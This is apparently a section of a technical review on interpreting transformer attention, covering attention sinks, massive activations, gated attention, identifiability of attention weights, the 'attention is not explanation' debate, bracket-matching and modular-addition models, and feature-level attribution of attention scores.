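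The evidence from training is mixed. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama-style models from scratch, changing a few settings at a time, and measured the sink ratio, the share of heads whose average weight on a sink exceeds a threshold. Heads with sinks gave most of their remaining attention to nearby tokens, which fits the idea that sinks keep heads from mixing in distant tokens.

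Over-mixing should lead to more sinks in models trained on longer texts, which offer more to mix, but Sun and colleagues found only a small increase. The sink ratio rose from 42.1% to 46.0% when they raised the maximum length from 256 to 4,096 tokens. It fell to 13.0% when they trained a model only on predictions made after at least about 1,000 tokens of context, though the model predicted text equally well. They conclude that models develop sinks mainly to make predictions from nearby words, which a head can do more easily if it has a way to ignore the rest.

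### Massive activations

Attention sinks usually occur at the same tokens as massive activations, which are components of the residual stream that are hundreds or thousands of times larger than normal. Several groups have tried to establish which causes the other.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, trace massive activations to one layer in each model they studied. In Qwen3-4B, that layer is layer 7, and attention sinks emerge in the next one. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) reports the same timing for Qwen3-4B. When Shi and colleagues masked some of the components that make the first token's vector rigid, the sinks weakened but did not disappear.

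Sun and colleagues explain how a massive activation can help produce a sink. Before each attention step, the model rescales the vector at every position to a standard length. If a few components are enormous, they make up almost all of the rescaled vector. First tokens from different texts then have nearly the same vector and nearly the same key, which gives heads a fixed target for their queries. In the seven Llama and Qwen models they tested, over 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first.

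Their training experiments show that sinks can also form without this help. The table compares four ways of normalising the vectors. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Normalisation | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, before each block | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra step after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Extra step after each block, with queries and keys normalised | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
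| DynamicTanh, which limits each component separately | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

The largest activation fell by 86% or more in all three alternatives, while the sink ratio stayed about the same or rose. Massive activations are therefore only one of the ways a sink can form in a model.

Chen, Lin and Yao (2026) argue in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* that the causation runs the other way during training. A gradient determines how training changes each part of a model. When a head attends strongly from many positions to one token, the gradients from all those positions flow back to that token, scaled by the same attention weights. The gradient of the value at position s is the sum of A_ts·g_t over all t, where g_t is the gradient of the head's output at position t. In the models they examined, the first token's gradient was typically 10 to 100 times the average for the tokens just after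 it.

The normalisation step passes back a smaller gradient when the vector it rescales is longer, so a massive activation reduces the concentrated gradient that reaches earlier layers. To test this, Chen and colleagues trained models with a modification that weakens the gradients flowing back through the values. The massive activations shrank, but the sinks remained.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Sinks may cause activations to grow during training, and the large activations may then supply the fixed keys that many heads use in the finished model. Both findings concern how sinks form, and either could be true whether a particular sink is a no-op or a broadcast.

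### Gated attention and changes to the softmax

If heads use sinks because they have no other way to add almost nothing, giving them another way should make the sinks disappear. Gated attention provides one by multiplying a head's output at each position by numbers between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the vector at that position using a learned matrix. When these numbers are close to 0, the head adds almost nothing, wherever it attends.

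In Sun and colleagues' experiments, a separate gate for each component of the head's output reduced the sink ratio from 46.0% to 4.5%, and one gate per head reduced it to 6.4%, with little change in perplexity. A single gate shared by all heads left the ratio at 31.2%, and gates that did not depend on the input left it above 41%. Heads evidently need to switch off individually and in response to the text, which strongly supports the no-op account of most sinks in these models.

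*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (Kim, Shin and Park, 2026) cites a similar result from the researchers who proposed this gate. In their models, average attention to the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. The Qwen3-Next models use the method.

In vision models, Fesser and colleagues found that gating reduced no-op sinks from 0.25 per image to zero but raised broadcast sinks from 0.09 to 3.80. Concentrated attention can thus become more common after gating, even though none of it comes from idle heads. The researchers then reduced broadcast sinks to 0.53 per image by adding a separate pathway for sharing information across the whole image and a penalty that discouraged using attention for this.

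Sun and colleagues measured how concentrated attention was, and Fesser and colleagues counted sinks of each kind. None of these measurements shows whether a person could infer a head's computation more accurately from gated patterns than from ungated ones.

Gating may make attention maps more informative, because with fewer sinks, more of the weight falls on tokens that may have content worth moving, and differences between those tokens are easier to see. But the map leaves out the gate, which also affects how much each token contributes. If a gated head puts a weight of 0.90 on a token whose transformed vector has length 5, and every gate is at 0.01, the contribution has a length of 0.045. That is no more than the sink contributed in the first example, but the large weight is now on a token with real content.

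Nearly closed gates like these may be common. In a gated Qwen model with a billion parameters, Kim and colleagues found that the gates let through, on average, less than 5% of the energy (squared length) of the heads' output, both in directions closely tied to sinks and in directions that were not. An idle head in a gated model can have any attention pattern, so the reader has to check the gate to find out whether a head is idle, whereas in an ordinary model a stripe at the first token at least hints that a head may be idle.

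Replacing softmax can remove the need for attention sinks. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* considers a task in which the model must act when a trigger appears and otherwise do nothing. A model with softmax attention can solve this task only if at least one layer puts nearly all its weight on the start marker (the sink) at some position without a trigger. ReLU attention replaces negative scores with zero and doesn't force the weights to sum to 1, so the model can solve the task without a sink. The proof is about what each kind of attention can compute, so it holds however the model is trained.

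A smaller change is to add 1 to the softmax denominator. This is equivalent to giving every head an extra position with a score of 0 and a value vector of zero, so an idle head can leave most of its weight unassigned. With either change, a row of the attention map can be nearly blank, which means that the head moved almost nothing, provided the value vectors are not unusually long. If the row is not blank, the reader still needs the lengths of the transformed vectors to tell which position contributed most.

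## Different attention patterns that compute the same function

Suppose a head attends to three positions whose values are the numbers 0, 1 and 2. With weights of (0.5, 0, 0.5), its output is 0.5·0 + 0.5·2 = 1. With weights of (0, 1, 0), its output is also 1. The head appears to combine the two outer positions in the first case and copy the middle one in the second, but the rest of the model receives the same number in both. Knowing the size of every value is enough to identify an idle head, but it doesn't resolve this ambiguity.

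Any weights of the form (s, 1 − 2s, s), with s between 0 and 0.5, also give 1. Any two such sets of weights differ by a multiple of (1, −2, 1), and adding that multiple changes neither the total weight nor the weighted average.

On a given input, a model computes one definite row of attention weights. But the head's output does not determine that row, and two models that compute the same function can have different rows.

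### Why longer inputs leave more freedom

In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) worked out when different attention patterns in a transformer compute the same function. They call a head's attention weights identifiable if the head's output uniquely determines them.

The transformed vectors f(x_1), …, f(x_n) are the rows of a matrix T, so a row of attention weights a produces the output a·T. Adding a vector z to a leaves the output unchanged if z·T = 0, that is, if z is in the left null space of T. A head's values have only d_v components, so at most d_v rows of T can be linearly independent, and the null space has at least n − d_v dimensions.

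The altered weights must also be ones that a softmax could return, so they must be positive and sum to 1. The sum stays at 1 only if the components of z sum to 0, which removes at most one more dimension. The original weights are all positive, so adding a small enough multiple of z keeps them positive. Alternatives therefore exist whenever n − d_v is greater than 1. With three positions and one-component values, 3 − 1 − 1 leaves one dimension, the direction (1, −2, 1).

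If a head has 64-component values and can attend to at least 66 positions, more than one set of attention weights gives the same output. If the values have 128 components and the text is 100,000 tokens long, the weights can change in at least 99,871 independent directions without affecting the output.

Some of these changes have to be tiny. In the example with values 0, 1 and 2, the head can output 0 only by putting all its weight on the first position, because any weight elsewhere raises the result. Brunner and colleagues note this exception for heads that put all their weight on one position. No other weights give the same output unless that position's vector is a weighted average of the others. A sharp pattern, such as the stripe of an induction head, may therefore leave much less room to change the weights than the number of dimensions suggests.

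### Removing the part that has no effect

Brunner and colleagues proposed splitting each row of weights into a part that lies in the null space and a part at right angles to it. They call the second part effective attention, because it alone determines the output. For the values 0, 1 and 2, both (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0) have the effective attention (0, 0.2, 0.4). The position with a value of 0 gets no weight, which is the desired result for an attention sink that contributes nothing. But the weights add up to 0.6, and in other cases some are negative, so they can't be read as shares of attention.

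The researchers compared raw and effective attention in BERT-base on Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens. Each head in BERT-base has 64-component values, and the two kinds of attention were identical on passages shorter than 64 tokens. On longer passages, they correlated less as length grew. In the middle layers, raw attention peaks at the [SEP] token, but effective attention does not. This fits the evidence from value norms that most of the attention weight on [SEP] moves little content.

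On short passages, however, effective attention doesn't remove an idle head's stripe at [SEP]. The vector there may be very short, but if it isn't exactly zero and the null space is empty, the method has nothing to subtract. Norm-based analysis doesn't have this problem.

*On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes another projection, called efficient attention, which gives a unique row whose weights still form a probability distribution. This makes the weights easier to compare between inputs. It doesn't show that the chosen row describes the computation better than the alternatives, since they all produce the same output.

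Another objection is that the head might never produce the alternative weights, because it computes them from queries and keys and can't set each one freely. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) therefore uses a stricter definition, which counts an alternative only if the head's own computation could produce it.

If the keys and values are fixed and only the query can change, a query with 64 components gives 64 numbers to adjust, and keeping a 64-component output constant imposes 64 conditions. By this rough count, there is usually no continuous range of alternative attention weights near the original ones, however long the text is. Most of the alternatives that Brunner and colleagues found can therefore be reached only by editing the attention weights directly, or by training that can also change the keys and values.

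### "Attention is not explanation"

A dispute in 2019 and 2020 centred on the same distinction between editing a model's attention weights and training a model that produces different ones. It began when Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights show which words are responsible for a prediction.

Most of their models were BiLSTMs, not transformers. A BiLSTM is a recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions and produces a vector for each word. One attention step then averages these vectors, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction. The tasks included judging film reviews, sorting news articles, finding diagnoses in hospital discharge summaries and answering questions.

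Jain and Wallace first compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient (how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in the word) and the change in the prediction after deleting the word. The rank correlation between attention and gradients, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, averaged between 0.08 and 0.47 depending on the dataset and class. In a simpler model that processed each word separately before averaging, it was between 0.48 and 0.84. They suspect that the recurrent layers cause the lower correlation, because the vector at one word can contain information from all the others.

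They then randomly shuffled each trained model's attention weights 100 times per text and recorded the median change in the prediction. In many cases, shuffling changed the prediction little even though the model had put a large weight on one word.

Finally, they searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and at most 0.69. For many texts, they found weights with a divergence close to this maximum.

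One of their examples is a negative film review that contains the words "what a waste of time". The model's weights highlighted "waste", which looks like a sensible reason for its verdict. The search found other weights that highlighted "was" and gave the same prediction, 0.01 on a scale where 1 is fully positive. Shuffling the original weights changed that prediction by a median of 0.006.

The diabetes task was an exception. When a discharge summary contained evidence of diabetes, changing the attention weights did change the prediction, probably because a few words are reliable signs of the disease.

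In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested attention weights by erasure. They set the largest weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and checked whether the model's decision changed, then did the same with a randomly chosen weight. If attention identifies what matters, there should be many texts where only removing the largest weight flips the decision, and almost none where only removing the random weight does. According to *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), a review of the dispute, they found that the weights often failed to identify the most important vectors.

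Serrano and Smith themselves point out a weakness of erasure. A question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which is enough to classify it. Removing the sentence with the largest weight then changes nothing, even if the model was using it. They still found the result surprising because their models usually spread attention over ten sentences or fewer.

### The reply, and what survived it

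In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the weak correlations but rejected the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the part of the model that computes them and searched for new ones separately for each text. They had not shown that any trained model would produce those weights.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that finding an alternative attention map is easy and proves little. Film reviews in the dataset average 179 tokens. Because the final layer is linear, the model's score for a review is a weighted average of one number per token, as in the example with 0, 1 and 2. By the dimension count above, the attention weights for a review of average length can change in 179 − 1 − 1 = 177 independent directions without changing the score. An attention map might still be one of several explanations of the prediction.

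To find out when attention is informative, they ran four tests of their own. They first set all the attention weights equal and retrained the models. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the rates of missed cases and false alarms. A perfect score is 1.

| Task | Learned attention | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.902 | 0.879 |
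| Film reviews, single sentences (SST) | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| News topics (AG News) | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| Hockey or baseball (20 Newsgroups) | 0.942 | 0.934 |

On the last three tasks, learned attention hardly improved the score. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", and that finding alternative weights on such tasks is no evidence about attention in general.

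Next, they trained eight more models from different random starts to see how much attention varies without an adversary. It varied surprisingly little on SST but a lot on discharge summaries of patients without diabetes, so the alternative attention patterns that Jain and Wallace found for those summaries are less impressive.

They also trained their own adversary, a whole model trained to make the same predictions as the original while attending as differently as possible, rather than editing the weights for each text. This worked on the classification tasks they kept, but the new weights were less extreme than those from the separate searches for each text.

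The last test gave the weights to a simpler network that sees each word without its neighbours. If the weights mark informative words, the network should do better with them.

| Weights given to the word-by-word network | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
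| Taken from the original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from the adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four tasks, the network performed better with the original model's attention weights than with weights it learned itself. It performed much worse with the adversary's weights, except on anaemia. This is good evidence that the attention weights learned in ordinary training aren't arbitrary.

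This result is weaker evidence that the weights describe how a model reaches its prediction, because the adversarial model also predicted well with its own weights. Its recurrent layers may have moved the evidence to the words it attended to. Its attention map would then accurately show where the vectors came from but be useless to a network that sees only the words.

The reply therefore refuted the argument that attention weights are meaningless because someone can edit them without changing the prediction. Two findings still held. Attention often disagrees with other measures of importance in these models, and separately trained models can make nearly the same predictions with different attention. The evidence for the second finding comes from the adversary that Wiegreffe and Pinter trained themselves.

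How easily different attention patterns can compute the same function depends on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that adversarial training produced different weights for classification but not for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Wiegreffe and Pinter had noticed that shuffling attention also affected predictions much more in question answering. A model has fewer places it can usefully attend to when the answer is in one part of the text.

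*The elephant in the interpretability room* mentions that Pruthi and colleagues proposed a method in 2020 for deliberately producing deceptive attention weights. This matters most to anyone who uses attention maps to audit a model, because the people who trained the model may have reasons to hide what it relies on.

### From recurrent classifiers to transformers

These numbers can't be carried over to transformers. The classifiers had one attention step just before the output, so new weights only had to preserve one or a few scores. A transformer has many heads in many layers. To leave all later computation unchanged, new weights for a head have to preserve every component of its output. If only the model's final prediction has to stay the same, the weights may be able to vary much more, since later layers can discard or offset a change.

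The null-space argument does carry over to transformers, because Brunner and colleagues derived it for them. The objection that editing attention weights is different from training a model that produces them also carries over. According to Kadem and Zheng, this dispute led researchers to move from looking at attention maps to intervening on heads. Finding out whether trained transformers use different patterns for the same task also requires a task simple enough that we can characterise all its solutions.

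### Balanced brackets

*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses Dyck languages, which are sets of strings with balanced brackets. With two types of bracket, "[()]" is valid and "([)]" is not. The model reads the beginning of a string and predicts the next bracket. An opening bracket of any type can come next unless the string has reached its maximum nesting depth, but a closing bracket must match the most recent unmatched opening bracket.

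The textbook method for matching brackets keeps the opening brackets in a stack, adding each one to the top and removing it when its partner arrives. The bracket on top then determines which closing bracket is allowed. One would therefore expect a transformer to have a head that attends to the last unmatched opening bracket. Earlier researchers had observed such stack-like patterns in trained models and shown how to build a transformer that uses them.

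Wen and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer can also generate these strings, at any length, with uniform attention in both layers. Each head gives equal weight to every position it can attend to, so its attention map is the same for all strings of the same length.

When the string `( [ ] [` follows a start marker, the next closing bracket has to be `]`, because the square bracket at position 4 is still open.

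The first layer computes the depth. Its head averages a +1 for every opening bracket, a −1 for every closing bracket and, in a separate component, a 1 for the start marker. There are four opening and two closing brackets among the seven positions, so the averages at the last position are 2/7 and 1/7. Their ratio is 2, the current depth. The start marker is necessary because a string and the same string written twice would otherwise have the same averages. The layer's MLP then labels each position with its bracket type and depth.

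In the second layer, the head copies a vector from each position that depends only on this label. Matching brackets have opposite vectors:

| Position | Token | Vector the head copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | start marker | 0 |
| 1 | ( | + round-1 |
| 2 | [ | + square-2 |
| 3 | ] | − square-2 |
| 4 | [ | + square-2 |
| 5 | ( | + round-3 |
| 6 | ) | − round-3 |

Here "square-2" is a direction in the residual stream that represents a square bracket at depth 2, and the other labels follow the same pattern. With a weight of 1/7 on every position, the matched pairs cancel and the output is (round-1 + square-2)/7. A normalisation step then scales this vector to length 1, which removes the factor of 1/7. The remaining directions represent the unmatched brackets. The label at the last position gives the depth as 2, so the MLP reads the bracket type at depth 2, which is square, and allows ].

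Inserting a hundred more matched pairs into the string doesn't change the prediction, because the pairs all cancel. A head with a stack-like pattern would put all its weight on position 4 and copy only square-2, which gives the same prediction.

### Why matched pairs must cancel

Cancellation is unavoidable in this kind of model. Wen and colleagues consider two-layer transformers whose first layer passes on only the type and depth of each bracket. They ask what the second layer's attention must look like for the predictions to be optimal at every length.

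Their proof resembles the pumping lemma, a standard tool in the theory of formal languages, which repeats part of a string to see what a machine can keep track of. Take a string that ends in a closing bracket and insert the same matched pair β times. The correct next token doesn't change. Before normalisation, the head's output becomes

v + β·u

where v comes from the original string and u is the joint contribution of one inserted pair. If u is not zero, then as β grows the term β·u dominates, and after normalisation the output approaches u divided by its own length. That limit contains nothing about which bracket in the original string is still open. Two strings that need different closing brackets would then get almost the same prediction, so the model would fail on one of them. Hence u must be zero.

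This restricts the attention scores. For an opening bracket o and its partner c, the contributions cancel only if their vectors point in opposite directions and the head weights them so that the lengths match. The difference between their scores must then equal the logarithm of the length of c's vector divided by the length of o's vector. Neither length depends on the query, so the difference has to be the same for every closing bracket from which the head might attend. In symbols, with e(·) for the first layer's output and q and q′ for two such closing brackets:

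(e(q) − e(q′)) · W_Q·W_Kᵀ · (e(o) − e(c))ᵀ = 0

Wen and colleagues call this the balance condition. It is necessary as long as every bracket's vector is non-zero after the normalisation step subtracts its mean. It is also sufficient if the first layer's vectors are linearly independent, because suitable values and a six-layer MLP can then complete the model. Uniform attention satisfies the condition because all the scores are equal. Many other patterns satisfy it too, because it fixes only the difference between matching brackets, and the head can still attend more to particular types or depths.

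Real models don't reach the optimum at every length, so Wen and colleagues also prove an approximate version. If the loss on strings of length N is small enough, a matched pair's contribution, relative to the part of the output that matters, is at most a constant divided by N. The bound shrinks with N because a string of length N can contain nearly N/2 matched pairs, and their combined contribution must not obscure the rest of the output.

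The approximate theorem applies only when the loss is extremely small. With two bracket types and an even chance of opening or closing, the loss on strings of N tokens must be below ε/16ᴺ, where ε is a small number. For 40 tokens that is less than 10⁻⁴⁸, which no ordinary training run would reach. The theorem makes balance plausible in trained models but doesn't guarantee it.

They also prove a similar result about weights. For any chosen matrix in a large enough random transformer, there are almost certainly two ways to delete connections that produce different functions but leave identical versions of that matrix. Inspecting that matrix alone therefore can't tell the two functions apart.

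### What training found

To test whether training finds the many attention patterns that provably work, Wen and colleagues trained transformers with two layers and one head per layer on bracket strings. The strings had two bracket types, a maximum depth of four and fewer than 28 tokens. All models predicted a string's final closing bracket from everything before it with at least 97% accuracy. A model with its attention fixed to be uniform reached more than 99%.

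Most of the learned patterns were not stack-like. They changed with the random start, the learning rate and the way the model encoded positions. To measure this, the researchers took the attention maps of two models on the same string, squared the difference in each cell and added up the results. On the string ]](((()))), they averaged this over models from 40 random starts:

| Second-layer attention | Average variation |
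|---|---|
| Random patterns, for comparison | 2.85 |
| Standard model without position encoding | 2.27 |
| Standard model with position encoding | 2.20 |
| Model with the restricted first layer | 0.24 |

The standard models differed from each other almost as much as random patterns do. Variation can exceed the 2.85 measured for random patterns, because those spread their weight widely, while two heads that each concentrate on a different position differ by 2 in a single row. In further experiments on two-layer models with a slightly different architecture, the variation in the second layer was 7.0 to 9.3, compared with 3.33 for random patterns. In the first layer it was at most 0.23, because attention there was close to uniform.

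On strings with unclosed brackets, the variation in standard models rose to 14.51 without position encoding and 11.92 with it. Wen and colleagues attribute this to some models attending mostly to the current position and others mostly to the first. If the first position was an attention sink, part of this difference is attention weight that moved little content.

The figure of 0.24 complicates the argument. The balance theorem allows models with a restricted first layer to have many different attention patterns. But when Wen and colleagues trained 40 such models with one form of the restriction, the models ended up with nearly the same pattern. The researchers suggest that the restriction itself guides training toward similar solutions. Other learning rates and other forms of the first layer produced different patterns.

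The restricted models also could not learn an exact stack-like pattern on strings such as ( [ ] [. Their labels contain only type and depth, so the square brackets at positions 2 and 4 have identical keys and must receive equal weight. The standard models are better evidence that training doesn't favour this pattern, because they could use positions.

### Whether the models computed the same function

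These models were not fully correct. When Wen and colleagues tested them on strings of 400 to 500 tokens, about 16 times the training length, accuracy was far from optimal, and they concluded that the models had not learned the right parsing algorithm. Even on short strings, two models that are each right 97% of the time could disagree on as many as 6% of inputs. The trained models therefore show that different patterns can give similar predictions on short strings, but the evidence that different patterns can compute exactly the same function comes from the proofs.

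The researchers also used the failures on long strings to test their theory. If matched pairs don't cancel completely, the errors should add up as a string gets longer. Among models with the restricted first layer, those that violated the balance condition more did worse on long strings. The researchers then penalized models during training for changing their predictions when extra matched brackets were put in front of a string. This reduced the violations and improved accuracy on long strings.

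On strings with brackets left open, the penalty helped again, but the size of the violation no longer predicted accuracy. Balance therefore helps a model generalise to longer strings but does not fully explain how well it does so. Because balance depends on values as well as scores, an attention map alone is not enough to check it.

Wen and colleagues also looked at attention patterns that seem easy to read. They trained a four-layer transformer to copy its input. Copying requires no parsing, and the residual stream already carries each token to the output at its own position. The model copied with more than 96% accuracy, but some of its heads attended only to closing brackets, which looks like parsing, so a pattern that seems easy to read can tell us as little about the task as a messy one.

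Their results count only against "myopic" methods, which examine one attention pattern or weight matrix at a time. They say the results do not contradict research into circuits, and that people may still be able to understand how a particular model works by studying its parts together.

### Two ways to add on a clock

The circuit-level studies that Wen and colleagues list as compatible with their results include *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), by Ziqian Zhong and colleagues. It concerns modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 when there are 12 numbers. Two algorithms for this task give the same answers but rely on attention in different ways.

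Both place the numbers on a circle. The number a has coordinates (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p, p is how many numbers there are, and k is a whole number that sets how many times they go around the circle.

The Clock algorithm adds the two angles. It uses the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

and a similar one for the sine. Each term multiplies something that depends on a by something that depends on b. An attention head can do this if its weights depend on one number and the values it copies depend on the other.

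The Pizza algorithm averages the two points instead, which takes only uniform attention. The midpoint between them is

(x, y) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The midpoint's direction gives half the sum of the angles, and an MLP can double it, for example by computing x² − y² and 2xy from the midpoint's coordinates (x, y). These equal cos²(w(a − b)/2) times the cosine and sine of w(a + b). On an ordinary clock face, 2 and 4 are at 60° and 120°. Their midpoint is in the direction of 90°, and doubling this gives 180°, the position of 6.

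The method has trouble with opposite numbers, such as 1 and 7, because their midpoint is the centre of the circle and has no direction. If p is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite numbers give a weak signal. A network can combine several values of k so that at least one gives a strong signal.

Both algorithms can therefore pass every test of addition, but a head whose attention weights are the same on every input can't be doing the multiplication in the Clock algorithm. Its output is the sum of one vector that depends on a and another that depends on b, with no products of the two, so any multiplication must happen in the MLP. Weights that change with the input don't prove that the model uses the Clock algorithm, because the rest of the model may not use the variation.

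## Why a head attends where it does, and what it finds there

An attention map labels its rows and columns with the input tokens, but the head works on the residual stream, where earlier layers have added other information. In the bracket models, for example, the second layer used type and depth labels that the map did not show. In a language model, the added information can come from anywhere earlier in the text.

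### What earlier heads leave at a position

Take a position j where the stream holds the token's embedding e plus a vector w that an earlier head wrote there. Leaving out normalisation and the division by √d, a later head at position i gives j the score

x_i·W_Q·W_Kᵀ·eᵀ + x_i·W_Q·W_Kᵀ·wᵀ

If the first term is close to zero and the second is large, the head attends to j for a reason unrelated to the token there. This is K-composition, which the induction head uses to match the label "preceded by Aunt".

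The head's output splits in the same way, into A_ij·e·W_V·W_O and A_ij·w·W_V·W_O. If the second part is much larger, the head mostly passes on what the earlier head brought to j. Elhage and colleagues call this V-composition. Suppose the earlier head put a weight of 0.9 on position k when it wrote w, and the later head puts 0.9 on j. The vector from k then reaches i through both OV circuits, multiplied by 0.81, although neither attention map shows a link between i and k.

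A later head's keys and values can also use different information from the same position. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "B" when asked what year World War II ended, given the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) proposed that one head copies the letter "B" to the tokens of "1945", where a "correct answer" feature is also active. A later head's key would then use the "correct answer" feature and its value would use the "B", but an attention map would show only that the head attends to "1945".

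Kamath and colleagues later found the "correct answer" feature in the attention scores of the heads involved. They report that the model's answer changed when they weakened this feature on option B's tokens and added it to another option's tokens.

### A head that attends to the odd one out

The head that attended from "Ivory" to "a" did so because an earlier head had copied a Zambian feature there, which is another case of K-composition. Luger and colleagues learned most of what they know about this head from experiments rather than from its attention patterns.

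The patterns showed that the head attends mainly between places, and sometimes involves people and sports teams, but it did not follow the obvious relationship between them. The head attended to the basketball player Jason Kidd from "Knicks" and not from "Nets", although Kidd is best known as a Net. In sentences the researchers then wrote themselves, the head attended from "Madrid" to Messi rather than Modrić, although only Modrić played for Real Madrid. It attended from "Europe" to Zambia, the only country in the list outside Europe.

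They named this behaviour same-set suppression and tested it on 185 sentences that each listed five cities as being in one country, though one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the other four.

The head computes a query vector for each country and a key vector for each city. After the averages were subtracted, a country's query had a mean cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and +0.01 with those of other cities. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities have a similarity of +0.17, so the query and key matrices reverse the sign. The head therefore lowers the scores of the country's own cities and leaves those of other cities almost unchanged, so the other cities get more of the attention weight.

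The Ivory Coast text fits this account only in part. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Lusaka", Zambia's capital, lowered the attention to "a" from 0.87 to 0.10, almost as low as with "Zambia". With the other 51 African countries, the median was 0.27. Most countries did not suppress the attention as "Zambia" did, but being a different country is not enough to produce a weight of 0.87. The roles are also reversed, since the head attends here from the country that doesn't fit, whereas in the test sentences it attends from a country to the city that doesn't fit.

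Knowing about suppression did not make the head's natural examples easy to interpret. Some had nothing to do with places, and in others all the places were in the same region. In many, it was hard to tell whether the pattern applied. Luger and colleagues conclude that they have isolated only part of what the head does with places. The 98% comes from sentences built to bring out the effect, so it is weak evidence of how far suppression explains the head's attention in ordinary text.

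They found the earlier head by looking for heads that attended between "a" and "chikumbuso", the name of the Zambian nonprofit, and checking what the OV circuit wrote. To test this link directly, one could remove the earlier head's output at "a" and check whether the attention from "Ivory" falls.

### Splitting a score into pairs of features

Luger and colleagues found the Ivory Coast and Zambian pair with QK attribution, a method that Kamath and colleagues introduced in July 2025. It uses sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few feature directions from a very large learned set. At the query position i and the key position j, this gives

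x_i = Σ_m a_m·u_m + b + r_i

x_j = Σ_n c_n·u_n + b + r_j

Each u is a feature's direction, and a_m and c_n measure how active the features are at the two positions. The vector b is a constant, and r is the part that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Because the score is linear in each of the two vectors, multiplying out gives

score = Σ_m Σ_n a_m·c_n·(u_m·W_Q·W_Kᵀ·u_nᵀ) + terms that contain b or r

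The factor in brackets depends only on the two features and the head's weights. If the factor were 0.5 for two features with activations of 2 and 3, that pair would add 3 to the score. Sorting the terms by size shows which pairs raised or lowered the score most.

A term that pairs b at the query with a feature at the key also matters, because it raises the score of every position that has the feature, whatever the current token is. Kamath and colleagues found such terms for name-related features in induction heads, which suggests that these heads have a general tendency to attend to names. If we ignore normalisation, terms with b at the key add the same amount to every position's score, so they cancel in the softmax.

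One bright cell on a map can have several causes. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a second "Aunt Mary" with "Sue" if the text has already mentioned an Aunt Mary Sue. The heads involved attend to "Sue" because of two separate matches:

| Feature at the query | Key feature "token after 'Mary'" | Key feature "name of an aunt or uncle" |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | strong | weak |
| "name of an aunt or uncle" | weak | strong |

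No single pair of directions could produce this table, because a query that matched both key features would also make the off-diagonal cells strong. The table is simplified, since Kamath and colleagues saw several other kinds of pair contributing.

### A complicated match joined to a simple copy

Breaking the attention score down into features makes the rhyming head in Claude Haiku 3.5 easier to understand. The head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", and a reader could easily miss why, because neither a line break nor any earlier "gleam" suggests a rhyme. According to Luger and colleagues, a query feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line matches a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The key feature is at the line break but describes the word before it, just as "preceded by Aunt" does in ordinary induction.

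The same decomposition of the OV circuit pairs features at the attended position with features in the output. The largest pair was "the current token is a line break" with "say a line break". The head therefore chooses a position in a complicated way, but what it does afterwards is simple enough that its OV circuit could belong to an induction head that copies exact repeats.

Luger and colleagues call this fuzzy induction. Other heads match words across languages, opposites, the first items of two lists, or "aunt" with "uncle". Heads that copy exact repeats tend to be in early layers and fuzzy ones in the middle layers. The usual induction score misses the fuzzy matches, because it averages a head's attention only over exact repeats of a token. (HeadVis's answer-selection head also has a complicated QK circuit and an OV circuit that copies.)

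### Attribution graphs with fixed attention

Reading a single score is useful only if we know which heads matter for the output. Ameisen and colleagues trace a model's computation on one prompt with an attribution graph. The graph's nodes are features, and its edges are the effects of one feature on another. They replace the MLPs with transcoders, networks that imitate an MLP using sparse features, and hold every attention pattern at the values it had on that prompt.

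With the patterns fixed, each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features. A contribution that goes from position j to position i through one head equals

c·A_ij·(u·W_V·W_O·tᵀ)

where c is the activation of the source feature, u the direction it writes and t the direction the target feature reads. The attention weight A_ij is a constant here. If a word affects the answer only by changing A_ij, the graph has no edge for that effect.

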